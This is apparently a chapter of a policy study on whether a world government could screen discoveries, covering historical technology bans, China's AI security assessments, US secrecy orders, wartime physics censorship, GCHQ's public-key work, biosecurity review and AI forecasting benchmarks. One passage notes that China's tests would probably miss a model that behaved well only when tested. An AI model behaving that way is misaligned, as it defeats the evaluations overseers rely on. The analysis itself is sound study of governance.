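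Wegner (2014), in *Defensive Modernization*, disputes the comparison of Austria with tsarist Russia because capitalism developed in the western half of the Habsburg Empire. He adds that Prussia had much the same political system as Austria in the early nineteenth century. Neither had a constitution before 1848, and nobles kept their privileges in both. Yet Prussia abolished its guilds and internal tariffs and let commoners start businesses. Wegner argues that the two differed because the German states had to compete with one another for revenue and independence, while the Habsburg emperor was powerful enough to neglect the economy. His explanation counts against the idea that political institutions determine economic policy, but it supports Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that rivals discourage rulers from blocking new technology.

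Prussia's nobles had the power to resist the reforms, but the reforming ministers bought them off with land and payments from the peasants they released. According to Wegner, the reformers expected the new economy to undermine the nobility eventually. The nobles, who were profiting from rising grain prices, did not foresee this or worry about it. A regime that relied on expert reviewers would run the same risk, because reviewers who secretly welcomed a discovery's long-term effects could recommend it for its immediate benefits.

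The government of Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, feared that factories would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would let them travel. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line in his reign, but RailStaff's *History of Russian Railways* (2015) describes three. The first opened in 1837, ran 23 km and carried 726,000 passengers in its first year. Nicholas approved the second, from Warsaw to the Austrian frontier, for military reasons, and it was first used to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary. The third ran 644 km between St Petersburg and Moscow.

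Nicholas favoured railways more than many of his ministers did. A *Slavic Review* notice of Haywood's *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia* (1969) credits Nicholas with overruling the pessimists, who had some reasonable arguments, including Russia's harsh climate, scarce private capital and excellent canal system. Russia's slow start on railways is therefore poor evidence of political fear. Nicholas seems to have built the lines that were useful to the state and done little to encourage the rest.

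Russia's defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 ended this policy. Nicholas's son Alexander II concluded that a backward country could not defend itself, so he freed the serfs and built many railways. Industrial towns grew, and so did political unrest, which led to the revolution of 1905. Nicholas's officials had been broadly right about the danger, but the revolution came half a century later, and the policy meant to prevent it had contributed to Russia's defeat in the Crimea. A world regime would not face the risk of such a defeat.

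### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Schwartz (2017) argues that the surviving sources do not support the story that two Ottoman sultans banned printing, in 1485 and 1515 (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2023). Many histories report these bans and say that printing stayed banned for more than two centuries. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* traces the story to early modern Europeans, from whom Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century. In Schwartz's view, the Europeans were expressing their sense of Ottoman inadequacy by asking why the Ottomans did not print. She adds that many scholars still ask this question and still expect printing to revolutionize society.

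Jewish and Christian communities in Istanbul had presses long before Muslims did. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* dates the first Turkish-Muslim printing house to 1727, when İbrahim Müteferrika opened it with the support of Sultan Ahmed III. Historians have blamed the delay on the sultans, scribes who feared for their income, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of setting Arabic script in type. Ayers's *Early Muslim Printing* states that Muslims were not allowed to print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800.

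Istanbul's press was licensed in 1727 but printed only about 13,000 copies by 1800, with long periods of inactivity. That is far fewer than the largest print run of a single indulgence in fifteenth-century Europe. If a ban had been the main obstacle, the licence should have led to many more books. Weak demand or high costs probably mattered more than the sultans' restrictions. The Ottoman case is therefore poor evidence that a government can suppress a technology for centuries, though writers often cite it as such.

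### Guns and new products in Japan

The literary scholar Noel Perrin made a similar claim about Japan in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), arguing that the Japanese abandoned firearms for more than 200 years after 1637. Historians in Japan reject this, according to Enomoto's article *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns, in 1588. But officials mostly enforced the order for swords, which distinguished warriors from everyone else, and let villagers keep guns for hunting.

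Local records show that the guns were common. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 firearms and the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. One lord even fined villagers who did not carry short swords.

The shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted the making and ownership of guns, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). For most of that time, villagers treated guns as farm tools for killing or frightening animals that damaged crops. People came to see guns as weapons against other people only in the 1840s, when they began to worry about masterless warriors and other armed drifters. The government had never removed the means of revolt, but it benefited from the custom of treating guns as farm tools, which a reviewer counting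 guns would have missed.

In 1721 the shogunate also issued an edict against new products. The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's magazine *パテントアトーニー* (2026) describes it as a complete ban on making them, except for festival items such as mechanical dolls. The Japan Patent Office links the edict to a general dislike of new things. The edict may be the closest any large state has come to banning invention outright, and some historians have blamed it for slow technical progress in the period. Kinoshita's (2014) study of its effect on mechanical technology, *江戸期における技術開発*, concludes that the edict's main purpose was to preserve existing economic and institutional arrangements.

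According to the patent attorneys' magazine, inventors passed on hard-to-copy techniques secretly or by word of mouth. A ban can therefore make screening harder, because it gives inventors a reason to hide what reviewers need to see.

Foreign pressure ended the shogunate's policies. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 had alarmed Japan's rulers, and in 1853 an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay. The shogunate began to modernize but fell in 1868. Its successors industrialized quickly while keeping much of industry in the hands of a few families close to the government. Acemoglu and Robinson see this as a way to benefit from new technology with as little risk of losing power as possible. In 1885 Japan passed a patent law to encourage invention, which the edict of 1721 had discouraged.

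### Copying machines in the Soviet bloc

Soviet governments worried more about anything that could reproduce a text than about factories. The physicist Vladimir Fridkin built an early photocopier in Moscow in 1953. By his own account, security officials had it destroyed a few years later because colleagues might use it to copy forbidden material. Soviet offices that acquired photocopiers kept them in locked rooms, and staff needed permission to make copies.

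Typewriters were harder to control, because every office needed them and people could own them privately. Dissidents typed banned works on thin paper with several carbon sheets, and readers retyped the copies for others. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground journal about human rights, circulated this way from 1968 until the early 1980s. Romania went furthest in restricting typewriters. A 1983 decree required owners to have a police permit and to give the police a sample of the machine's type every year, so that investigators could trace anonymous leaflets.

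These controls kept forbidden writing slow and dangerous to produce, but did not stop it. In Poland, where Western supporters smuggled in printing equipment, an underground weekly could print tens of thousands of copies. The difference suggests that controlling the machines had some effect, though Poland also had a much larger opposition.

The Soviet Union dropped its strict rules on photocopiers in 1989, and Romania's decree ended with the regime that December. The Soviet reforms were partly a response to competition with the West, since an economy that rationed photocopies was poorly prepared to use computers. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also relaxing censorship generally, so it had less reason to guard the machines.

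### China's security assessments

China has the closest thing to a working political screen for new technology. In 2017 its national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules on new technologies in online news services. Before introducing a new technology or function that could influence opinion or mobilize people, a news provider must assess the risks and correct any problems. It then sends a report to the national or provincial regulator, which arranges its own assessment.

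In 2018 the regulator and the Ministry of Public Security extended the idea to all internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", including forums, chat groups, short videos and livestreams. The company does the assessment itself or hires someone else, and files the report with the local internet regulator and police before launch. Officials can question the report or inspect the company. The company must repeat the assessment if a new technology greatly changes the service or the number of users rises sharply. Reassessing a service as it grows would be a sensible precaution with a network like VK, which affected protest only after it had enough users.

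The assessment covers whether the company checks users' identities, keeps records of their activity, can remove banned material and stop it from spreading, and will help the police. Officials do not have to forecast how the service will change people's opinions, which is the hardest part of screening. They only have to recognize that many people could use it to communicate and make sure the state can intervene. This approach works only for services that a company continues to run.

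Generative AI came under the same system in August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if the service could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice a company applies through its provincial regulator, which tests the model before the national regulator decides.

A technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with incitement to overthrow the state. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should. The standard can limit both misses and false alarms because the examiners have already decided which questions are dangerous. It allows far more misses than the regime in the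 error budget could tolerate, but a bad answer from a chatbot is rarely a threat to the government, and the police can deal with many of the consequences.

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed this process, and the total had passed 600 by the start of 2026. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass but not the number that fail, so it is hard to tell from the totals how strict it is. Apps built on an approved model now need only register locally. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Draft rules published in December 2025 would require an assessment of AI companions once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

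All these rules apply to products, not scientific results. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company or university does not offer to the public in China. Researchers there can publish a new way to train a model without an assessment under these rules, even if someone later uses it to build a service that the regulator would have blocked. The first draft of the measures lacked this exemption and was stricter in other ways too. The regulator probably relaxed it because Chinese companies were trying to catch up with American ones. China's screening is therefore evidence that a government can inspect hundreds of services, but not much evidence about whether one could judge a million scientific papers.

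### Whether AI weakens the states that use it

Some writers doubt that authoritarian governments can control AI. The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make such states less secure in the long run. AI systems can move across borders and attack from a distance, and threats of prison and appeals to loyalty or honour don't work on them. AI may also put many people out of work while tying the state to an unstable world economy, so a government whose popularity depends on growth could lose control of both its machines and its citizens.

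Veitch offers arguments but no measurements, and some of the arguments apply only while there are other countries. Under a world regime, hostile systems would have no foreign territory to operate from. The regime would still have booms and slumps, but it could support the unemployed if its machines produced enough. Punishment also matters less than he suggests, since a government that controls the computers can switch off or retrain a system, except for any copies it can't find.

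His point about loyalty is more serious, although a machine can behave reliably without feeling loyal. China's tests sample a model's answers to known kinds of questions, so they would probably miss a model that behaved well only when tested.

Other evidence points the other way, at least in the short run. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems in countries including China, Russia and the United States, and found that such systems can increase a government's power to coerce people and weaken checks on that power. Chinese police also seem to have reduced unrest with facial recognition. But Sania and colleagues deliberately chose surveillance, predictive policing and similar systems, the uses of AI most likely to help a government. None of this research measures whether AI makes a regime last longer, and widespread use is too recent for anyone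 to know.

### How long the restrictions lasted

| Case | What the government restricted | Period | Apparent effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Steam railways and large factories | 1790s–1848 | Slower industrial growth; revolution came anyway | Revolution |
| Russia | Most railways and industry | 1825–1855 | Delayed the growth of industrial towns | Defeat in the Crimean War |
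| Ottoman Empire | Some printing in Arabic script | Disputed; religious texts until after 1800 | Unclear, since demand was also low | A licence in 1727, then gradual change |
| Japan, guns | Making and owning firearms | 1600s–1860s | Guns remained common but rarely served as weapons | Fear of disorder, then foreign pressure |
| Japan, new products | Nearly all of them, on paper | 1721–1868 | Some inventors kept their methods secret | Fall of the shogunate |
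| Soviet bloc | Photocopiers and, in Romania, typewriters | 1950s–1989 | Kept underground editions small | Reform and revolution |
| China | Online services that could mobilize people | Since 2017 | Not measured | Still in force |

Governments were most successful at controlling things that were large, visible or hard to obtain without the state's help. Nobody could build a railway in secret, and a Soviet citizen couldn't buy a photocopier. Small things that people needed for everyday work, such as guns and typewriters, stayed in use, and officials could only register them or limit who could own them. A discovery that people could write down on a page would be even harder to control, and none of these governments tried to examine every scientific result.

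Foreign competition ended the restrictions in Russia, was decisive in Japan and contributed in the Soviet Union. A world regime would have no foreign competitors, so it could expect to keep such restrictions longer than any of these governments did, although Austria's ended after a revolution at home. The longest restrictions lasted only about two and a half centuries, a tiny fraction of a million years.

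Most of the technologies these governments feared had already spread in rival countries, so they could also judge them by their effects there. Francis I could see what factories were doing to English towns, and Soviet officials knew what Western offices did with photocopiers. A world regime would have no such examples unless it let some of its own provinces try each invention first.

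## Secrecy orders and dual-use review in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have screened individual inventions and scientific papers, which China's rules for online services do not cover. Reviewers looked for results that could help an enemy army or a terrorist, not for threats to whoever held office. Judging political effects is harder, so if these reviewers often missed dangerous results or failed to contain them, a political screen would probably do worse.

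### How a patent becomes secret

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so patent offices receive detailed accounts of new technology before the public does. In Britain, the Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office stop publication of anything that might harm national security or public safety. The American system, which is based on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, is better documented.

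Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that a group at the US Patent Office checks applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to the agencies concerned. The current list is secret, but the 1971 version became public through a freedom-of-information request. It includes chemical weapons and noise devices for psychological warfare, but also inflatable boats and solar generators. Another entry covers any weapons system with components that "would bring about a unique result or results", which describes almost every new weapon. A regime worried about independent villages would also want solar generators on its list, though its concern would be that villages could produce their own electricity.

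The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets a legal test that depends on who owns the invention. If the government has a property interest in it, the agency's head only has to think that publication "might" harm national security. For a private invention, a defence agency has to conclude that publication "would" do so. The Patent Office must then impose the order. In peacetime an order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely by stating that the national interest still requires it. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though Nestor thinks they are unlikely to succeed because they may not know why the agency objected.

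At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's counts. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and lifted 40. From 2020 through 2024, they imposed 674 and lifted 81. None of the 356 went to private inventors, who received about 15 a year on average over those five years. Most orders cover work that the government did or paid for, so agencies usually know about the invention already and have much less practice at spotting dangers in applications from outsiders.

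The totals grow partly because officials face no penalty for renewing an unnecessary order but might face one for lifting an order too early. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released in 2018, the Patent Office had no record of it. Some of the inventions may have been obsolete by then.

Reviewers also see only what inventors file, so they never see a method that a company keeps as a trade secret. Sometimes they see an invention too late, because American law lets inventors publish first and apply for a patent up to a year afterwards. Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 weakened secrecy orders by widening the exceptions for earlier disclosure, especially disclosure abroad.

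### Eleven thousand secret inventions

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines the roughly 11,200 secrecy orders the Patent Office issued during the Second World War, about one for every 25 applications. That rate is closer to what a regime would need than the rate between 2005 and 2015, which was about one in 5,000.

Examiners in 65 specialist divisions picked out patent applications related to defence, and technical staff from four agencies reviewed them. One agency's recommendation was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted an order. Lifting one took two to six months. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether the information could help the enemy. Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear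 energy.

The reviewers seem to have recognized important work. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. But citations measure how useful an invention was to other inventors, and nobody has tested how much the enemy would have gained from the secret inventions.

Gross tested whether the orders kept inventions out of public view by tracking 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Before 1945, other patents and books used terms from secret patents no more than terms from ordinary ones. When the orders ended in 1945, use of the terms from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. Terms from inventions that the reviewers had examined and cleared showed no such jump in books.

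This is good evidence that the secrets stayed out of print for up to five years. It doesn't show that the enemy never learned them, since spies' reports would not have been published. Other wartime security measures also helped keep the inventions hidden, and a foreign team that made the same discovery might have used a different name for it.

Firms that had a large share of their applications made secret were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Gross can't be sure whether the affected firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Officials who discussed a peacetime system in 1945 feared that it would lead inventors to work in secret, as Japan's ban on new products had done.

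The chemical company Du Pont's catalogues give some idea of what customers missed. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in them, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none from secret patents. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

Gross then compared applications that stayed secret for years with those from 1945, which stayed secret for only months. Among inventors without government contracts, the 1945 applications were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation, relative to ordinary patents of the same field and year. The difference came mainly from citing inventions made three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work in these fields for a few years without permanently suppressing the ideas.

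Government contractors' secret patents showed no such loss, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with approved people. If so, a regime could keep much of the scientific benefit of a suppressed result by letting all its trusted researchers read it.

### A censorship that others could see

The physicists who failed to agree on secrecy in 1939 succeeded a year later without the government's help. When Leo Szilard asked an official uranium committee to act, an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee for American journals in April 1940. Editors agreed to send it their papers on fission. According to Weart, the committee circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones for publication and shared the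 rest with only a limited number of researchers.

One withheld result may have affected the war. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he withheld it after a senior colleague at Columbia University made the same request. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never had enough of. A reviewer could not have known how much secrecy would matter, because much of its effect depended on a mistake the Germans had not yet made.

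In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton University sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. Turner didn't realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, but a few weeks later the *Physical Review* published the first step of that route, which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had observed in California. According to Weart, they had not seen the connection between their new element and fission.

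The protests that followed helped Breit establish complete censorship within weeks. The next discovery in the series was plutonium. Bernstein reports in *Secrets* that its discoverers submitted two letters to the same journal, and that the details remained unpublished until after the war.

Readers of the journals could see that papers were missing. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and said the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 urging a Soviet programme, according to The New York Review of Books in its review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

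The story may exaggerate the effect of the missing papers. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. In October 1941, spies had already sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, though the police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a modest project in September 1942 and made it urgent only after Hiroshima. Still, Flerov had worked out what the secret research was about without any leak. A regime's opponents could learn as much from a subject on which papers had stopped appearing as from a banned battery, unless the regime published enough harmless papers to fill the gap.

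The censorship had also started too late for some results. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway describes a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, on calculating how much material a chain reaction needs. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it. He based his secret warning to the British government that a bomb was practical on the paper, and two Soviet physicists used it in 1941 to reach much the same conclusion.

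### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, the subject and title of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. Information in this category, which lawyers call "born secret", is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whether or not an official has seen it. Reviewers don't have to judge each result before it becomes secret, but someone must decide to release it. The government still needs another way to learn that a private person has had an idea the rule covers.

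Secrecy also doesn't help much when the pieces are already public. In early 1946 a group of physicists submitted a textbook on atomic energy to a publisher and ran into trouble over secrecy. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that they insisted any physicist could have worked out the contents from recent journals and the official history the government had released in August 1945. Soviet scientists had also read that history.

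In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist without access to secret documents. It obtained an injunction but dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The lawsuit gave readers reason to believe an amateur's theory they might otherwise have dismissed, and Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government had leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

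The hydrogen bomb is another discovery that a rival state later made independently. Soviet spies supplied detailed plans of the first atomic bomb, but Holloway found no evidence of useful leaks about the hydrogen bomb. The one early American idea that Moscow obtained was misleading. Soviet physicists still tested a weapon with features similar to the American design in 1955, three years after the first American test.

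### What GCHQ thought it had found

In ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which someone has to deliver safely beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, an engineer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method in 1973. He worked it out at home one evening, in his head because the rules did not allow him to write such things down there. A few months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

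GCHQ kept this secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then the ideas had been public for two decades. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the general idea and their own method of agreeing a key in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found their version of Cocks's method in 1977. None of them knew about the British work. Ralph Merkle, then a student, had begun developing a related idea in 1974.

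The table also lists a method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

| Secret result | First known to | Found independently by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Practical public-key method | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
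| Agreeing a key in public | GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, published 1990 | About 16 years |
| Hydrogen bomb of the American type | United States, tested 1952 | Soviet Union, tested 1955 | 3 years |

These gaps probably make secrets look more fragile than they are, because the table can't include secrets that nobody has rediscovered. They do show that a government can keep its documents secret while others discover the same idea independently. GCHQ kept its papers secret for 27 years, but outside researchers arrived at Ellis's idea after about six.

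GCHQ kept the result secret because everything its cryptographers wrote was secret, not because it foresaw encrypted shopping or private messages between dissidents. Ellis had been looking for a cheaper way to supply keys to the armed forces, and Ralph Benjamin, then the agency's chief scientist, later said he had thought the discovery most important for military use. The computers of the time were too slow to make it attractive. Williamson came to doubt the whole approach because nobody could prove it was secure, so he delayed writing up some of his work.

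Digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message and whether someone has altered it, do not appear in the papers that GCHQ later released. Diffie and Hellman, who were thinking about business between strangers on computer networks, discussed them in their first major paper. The British had been thinking about an army. As with dynamite, experts understood how a discovery worked and judged it by their own organization's needs.

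GCHQ had a working method, some of the best cryptographers in the world and three years to consider it before anyone published, but it understandably missed uses that depended on cheap computers and the internet. A political screener would rarely have better conditions. If the government wanted to keep strong encryption from the public, the reviewers would have made the right decision for it, but without knowing why the decision mattered.

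### Secrecy orders and voluntary review in cryptography

The NSA had long faced little competition in cryptography and was slow to respond when outsiders took up the subject. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break the export laws. Hellman presented some of his students' work himself at a conference that autumn because lawyers thought Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student.

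In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device designed by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a cheap voice scrambler for radios designed by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. After protests in the press and from Davida's university, the office lifted the order on Davida's device in June and the order on the scrambler in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later described the scrambler order as an attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed.

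The reviewers stopped two minor inventions, but they seem not to have issued a secrecy order for the important one, which the MIT team had applied to patent in December 1977. An order would have achieved little by then, because a *Scientific American* column had made the method public in August.

Inman then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disputes, but researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

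A voluntary system lets reviewers notice a danger but gives them little power to contain it. In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to release it. Copies had already gone to outside readers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Compulsory orders didn't work reliably either. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute to keep secret a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They were foreigners who had done the work abroad and had already presented it at conferences. The order required them to warn every American who knew about the method not to disclose it. The government withdrew the order within weeks.

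### Dual-use research in biology

Biological research is harder to keep secret in advance, because most of it is public and much of it is medical. Review policies therefore list kinds of results that need extra attention, broadly those that could make a disease more harmful or easier to spread, or defeat vaccines, treatments and tests. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on such research. In Britain, three of the main funders announced in 2005 that applicants would have to consider whether others could misuse their work.

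The board's best-known case began in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both projects, but the dispute over them began only when the papers were ready. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta that September.

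In December the board advised both journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It wanted the government to share those details with scientists who needed them, but officials could not find a practical and legal way. In February 2012 a group made up largely of influenza specialists met at the World Health Organization and favoured eventually publishing the work in full.

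The board reconsidered in March, after reading revised manuscripts and receiving a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Members who changed their minds said the new versions made the risks and benefits clearer. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organizers had designed the meeting to produce the result it did. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. Both papers appeared by June.

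Journals report few cases like this. The American Society for Microbiology received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002 and gave two additional security review. Of the 155 biomedical journals that answered a 2011 survey by David Resnik and colleagues, 5.8% had reviewed dual-use research in the previous five years and 7.7% had a written policy on it. These figures can't show whether dangerous papers are rare or whether editors overlook them. McMillan and Abelson's 1940 paper would not have been counted, because neither they nor the editor saw a danger in it.

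In May 2024 the White House issued a single policy to replace several older ones. It covered more organisms and toxins and set stricter rules for work that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Under the policy, review begins before the experiment instead of at publication. Researchers first assess their own projects, then a committee at their institution checks the assessment, and the funding agency has to approve plans for managing the risk.

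The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days. In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, work that could make a pathogen or toxin more harmful in specified ways. The deadline passed in September without a replacement, so institutions entered 2026 with both the 2024 policy and the suspension in force. These rules mainly cover federally funded research. The order also called for a plan to cover privately funded work, which the government has much less power to control.

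### How far reviewers agree

Direct measurements of agreement between reviewers are scarce, because agencies seldom give the same paper to several reviewers separately and publish the answers. The votes on H5N1 are some of the best evidence available. The board first backed restricting both papers, then four months later unanimously cleared one and split two to one over the other. The split shows that careful experts can read the same evidence and disagree about a single paper. Members changed their minds between the votes partly because of new information, so the reversal doesn't show that they were judging at random.

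The decision rule matters when opinions differ this much. A majority vote released Fouchier's paper, but it would have stayed secret under the wartime patent rule, where one objection was enough.

Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. Crystal Boddie and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that specialists' estimates of the chance of a large biological attack within ten years averaged about 58% and covered most of the possible range. No such attack took place, though one outcome can't prove the average wrong. Reviewers whose estimates differ this much will weigh the same paper very differently.

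### Failures that one regime could reduce

A regime that controlled all research would gain most in containing dangers it had already recognized. American censors could not control French and Soviet physicists, or later Israeli and Dutch scientists. Such a regime would have no foreign scientists to persuade, and if one of its own laboratories rediscovered a secret, the same reviewers would receive the result.

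A world regime would still have leakers, although they would have no foreign government to serve. People could also rediscover suppressed results on their own. The regime could find and guard factories like those the Manhattan Project needed, but Cocks needed only an evening and a good education in mathematics. In most of the known cases, people outside official control rediscovered the suppressed result within a few years. Even if the regime restricted education and research so severely that this happened only once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that a result would stay hidden for 10,000 years would be only about 1 in 22,000. For discoveries that need no equipment, the regime would have to use the delay to remove the weaknesses they exploit.

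A single review office would also make some failures to recognize danger rarer. Szilard knew about Turner's paper but had no control over McMillan and Abelson's, whereas a single office could have read both. It would do less to prevent mistakes like GCHQ's, which came from considering only the uses that mattered to the agency. Outsiders showed GCHQ other uses for its discovery. A regime that suppressed the result everywhere would never learn of those uses, and might release a related result because it didn't understand the first.

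Harmless work would probably suffer more under such a regime than it has in the United States. American officials have had to contend with courts, universities, newspapers and inventors who wanted their patents, and they lifted the largest set of secrecy orders because the war ended. A regime that always feared its opponents would have no similar reason to lift its orders. The harm to science might still be modest if all the regime's researchers were trusted AI systems that could read the suppressed results, as wartime contractors could read some of each other's. Even then, the public would go without the products, and the regime would lose whatever people outside the approved group might have done with the ideas.

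## Tests and early cases of screening research done by AI

A regime that left its research to AI systems would probably need AI reviewers too, since people could not read the results fast enough. Researchers have tested how well AI systems forecast events and predict the outcomes of experiments, but they have done much less testing of whether the systems can recognize dangerous research. No published test measures how well AI systems predict the political effects of a discovery.

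### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that a program generates the rest from databases. One of these databases, ACLED, records protests and armed clashes, so some of the questions are political. The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

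Superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points in a comparison that included models from October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that this lead equaled about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. AI seems to have caught up by July. But the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead, and that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

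Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between professional forecasters and automated bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that their lead over a team of the ten best bots was 0.26 points in summer 2026. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals, which suggests that a regime could not make up for mediocre AI reviewers by adding more of them.

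People with a stake in these results disagree about what they mean. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that ForecastBench uses questions like whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record, which forecasters can work out from climate data, instead of questions about new political situations with little data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many AI systems entering, one was bound to pass the human score by luck eventually. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks AI is close, partly because it has begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

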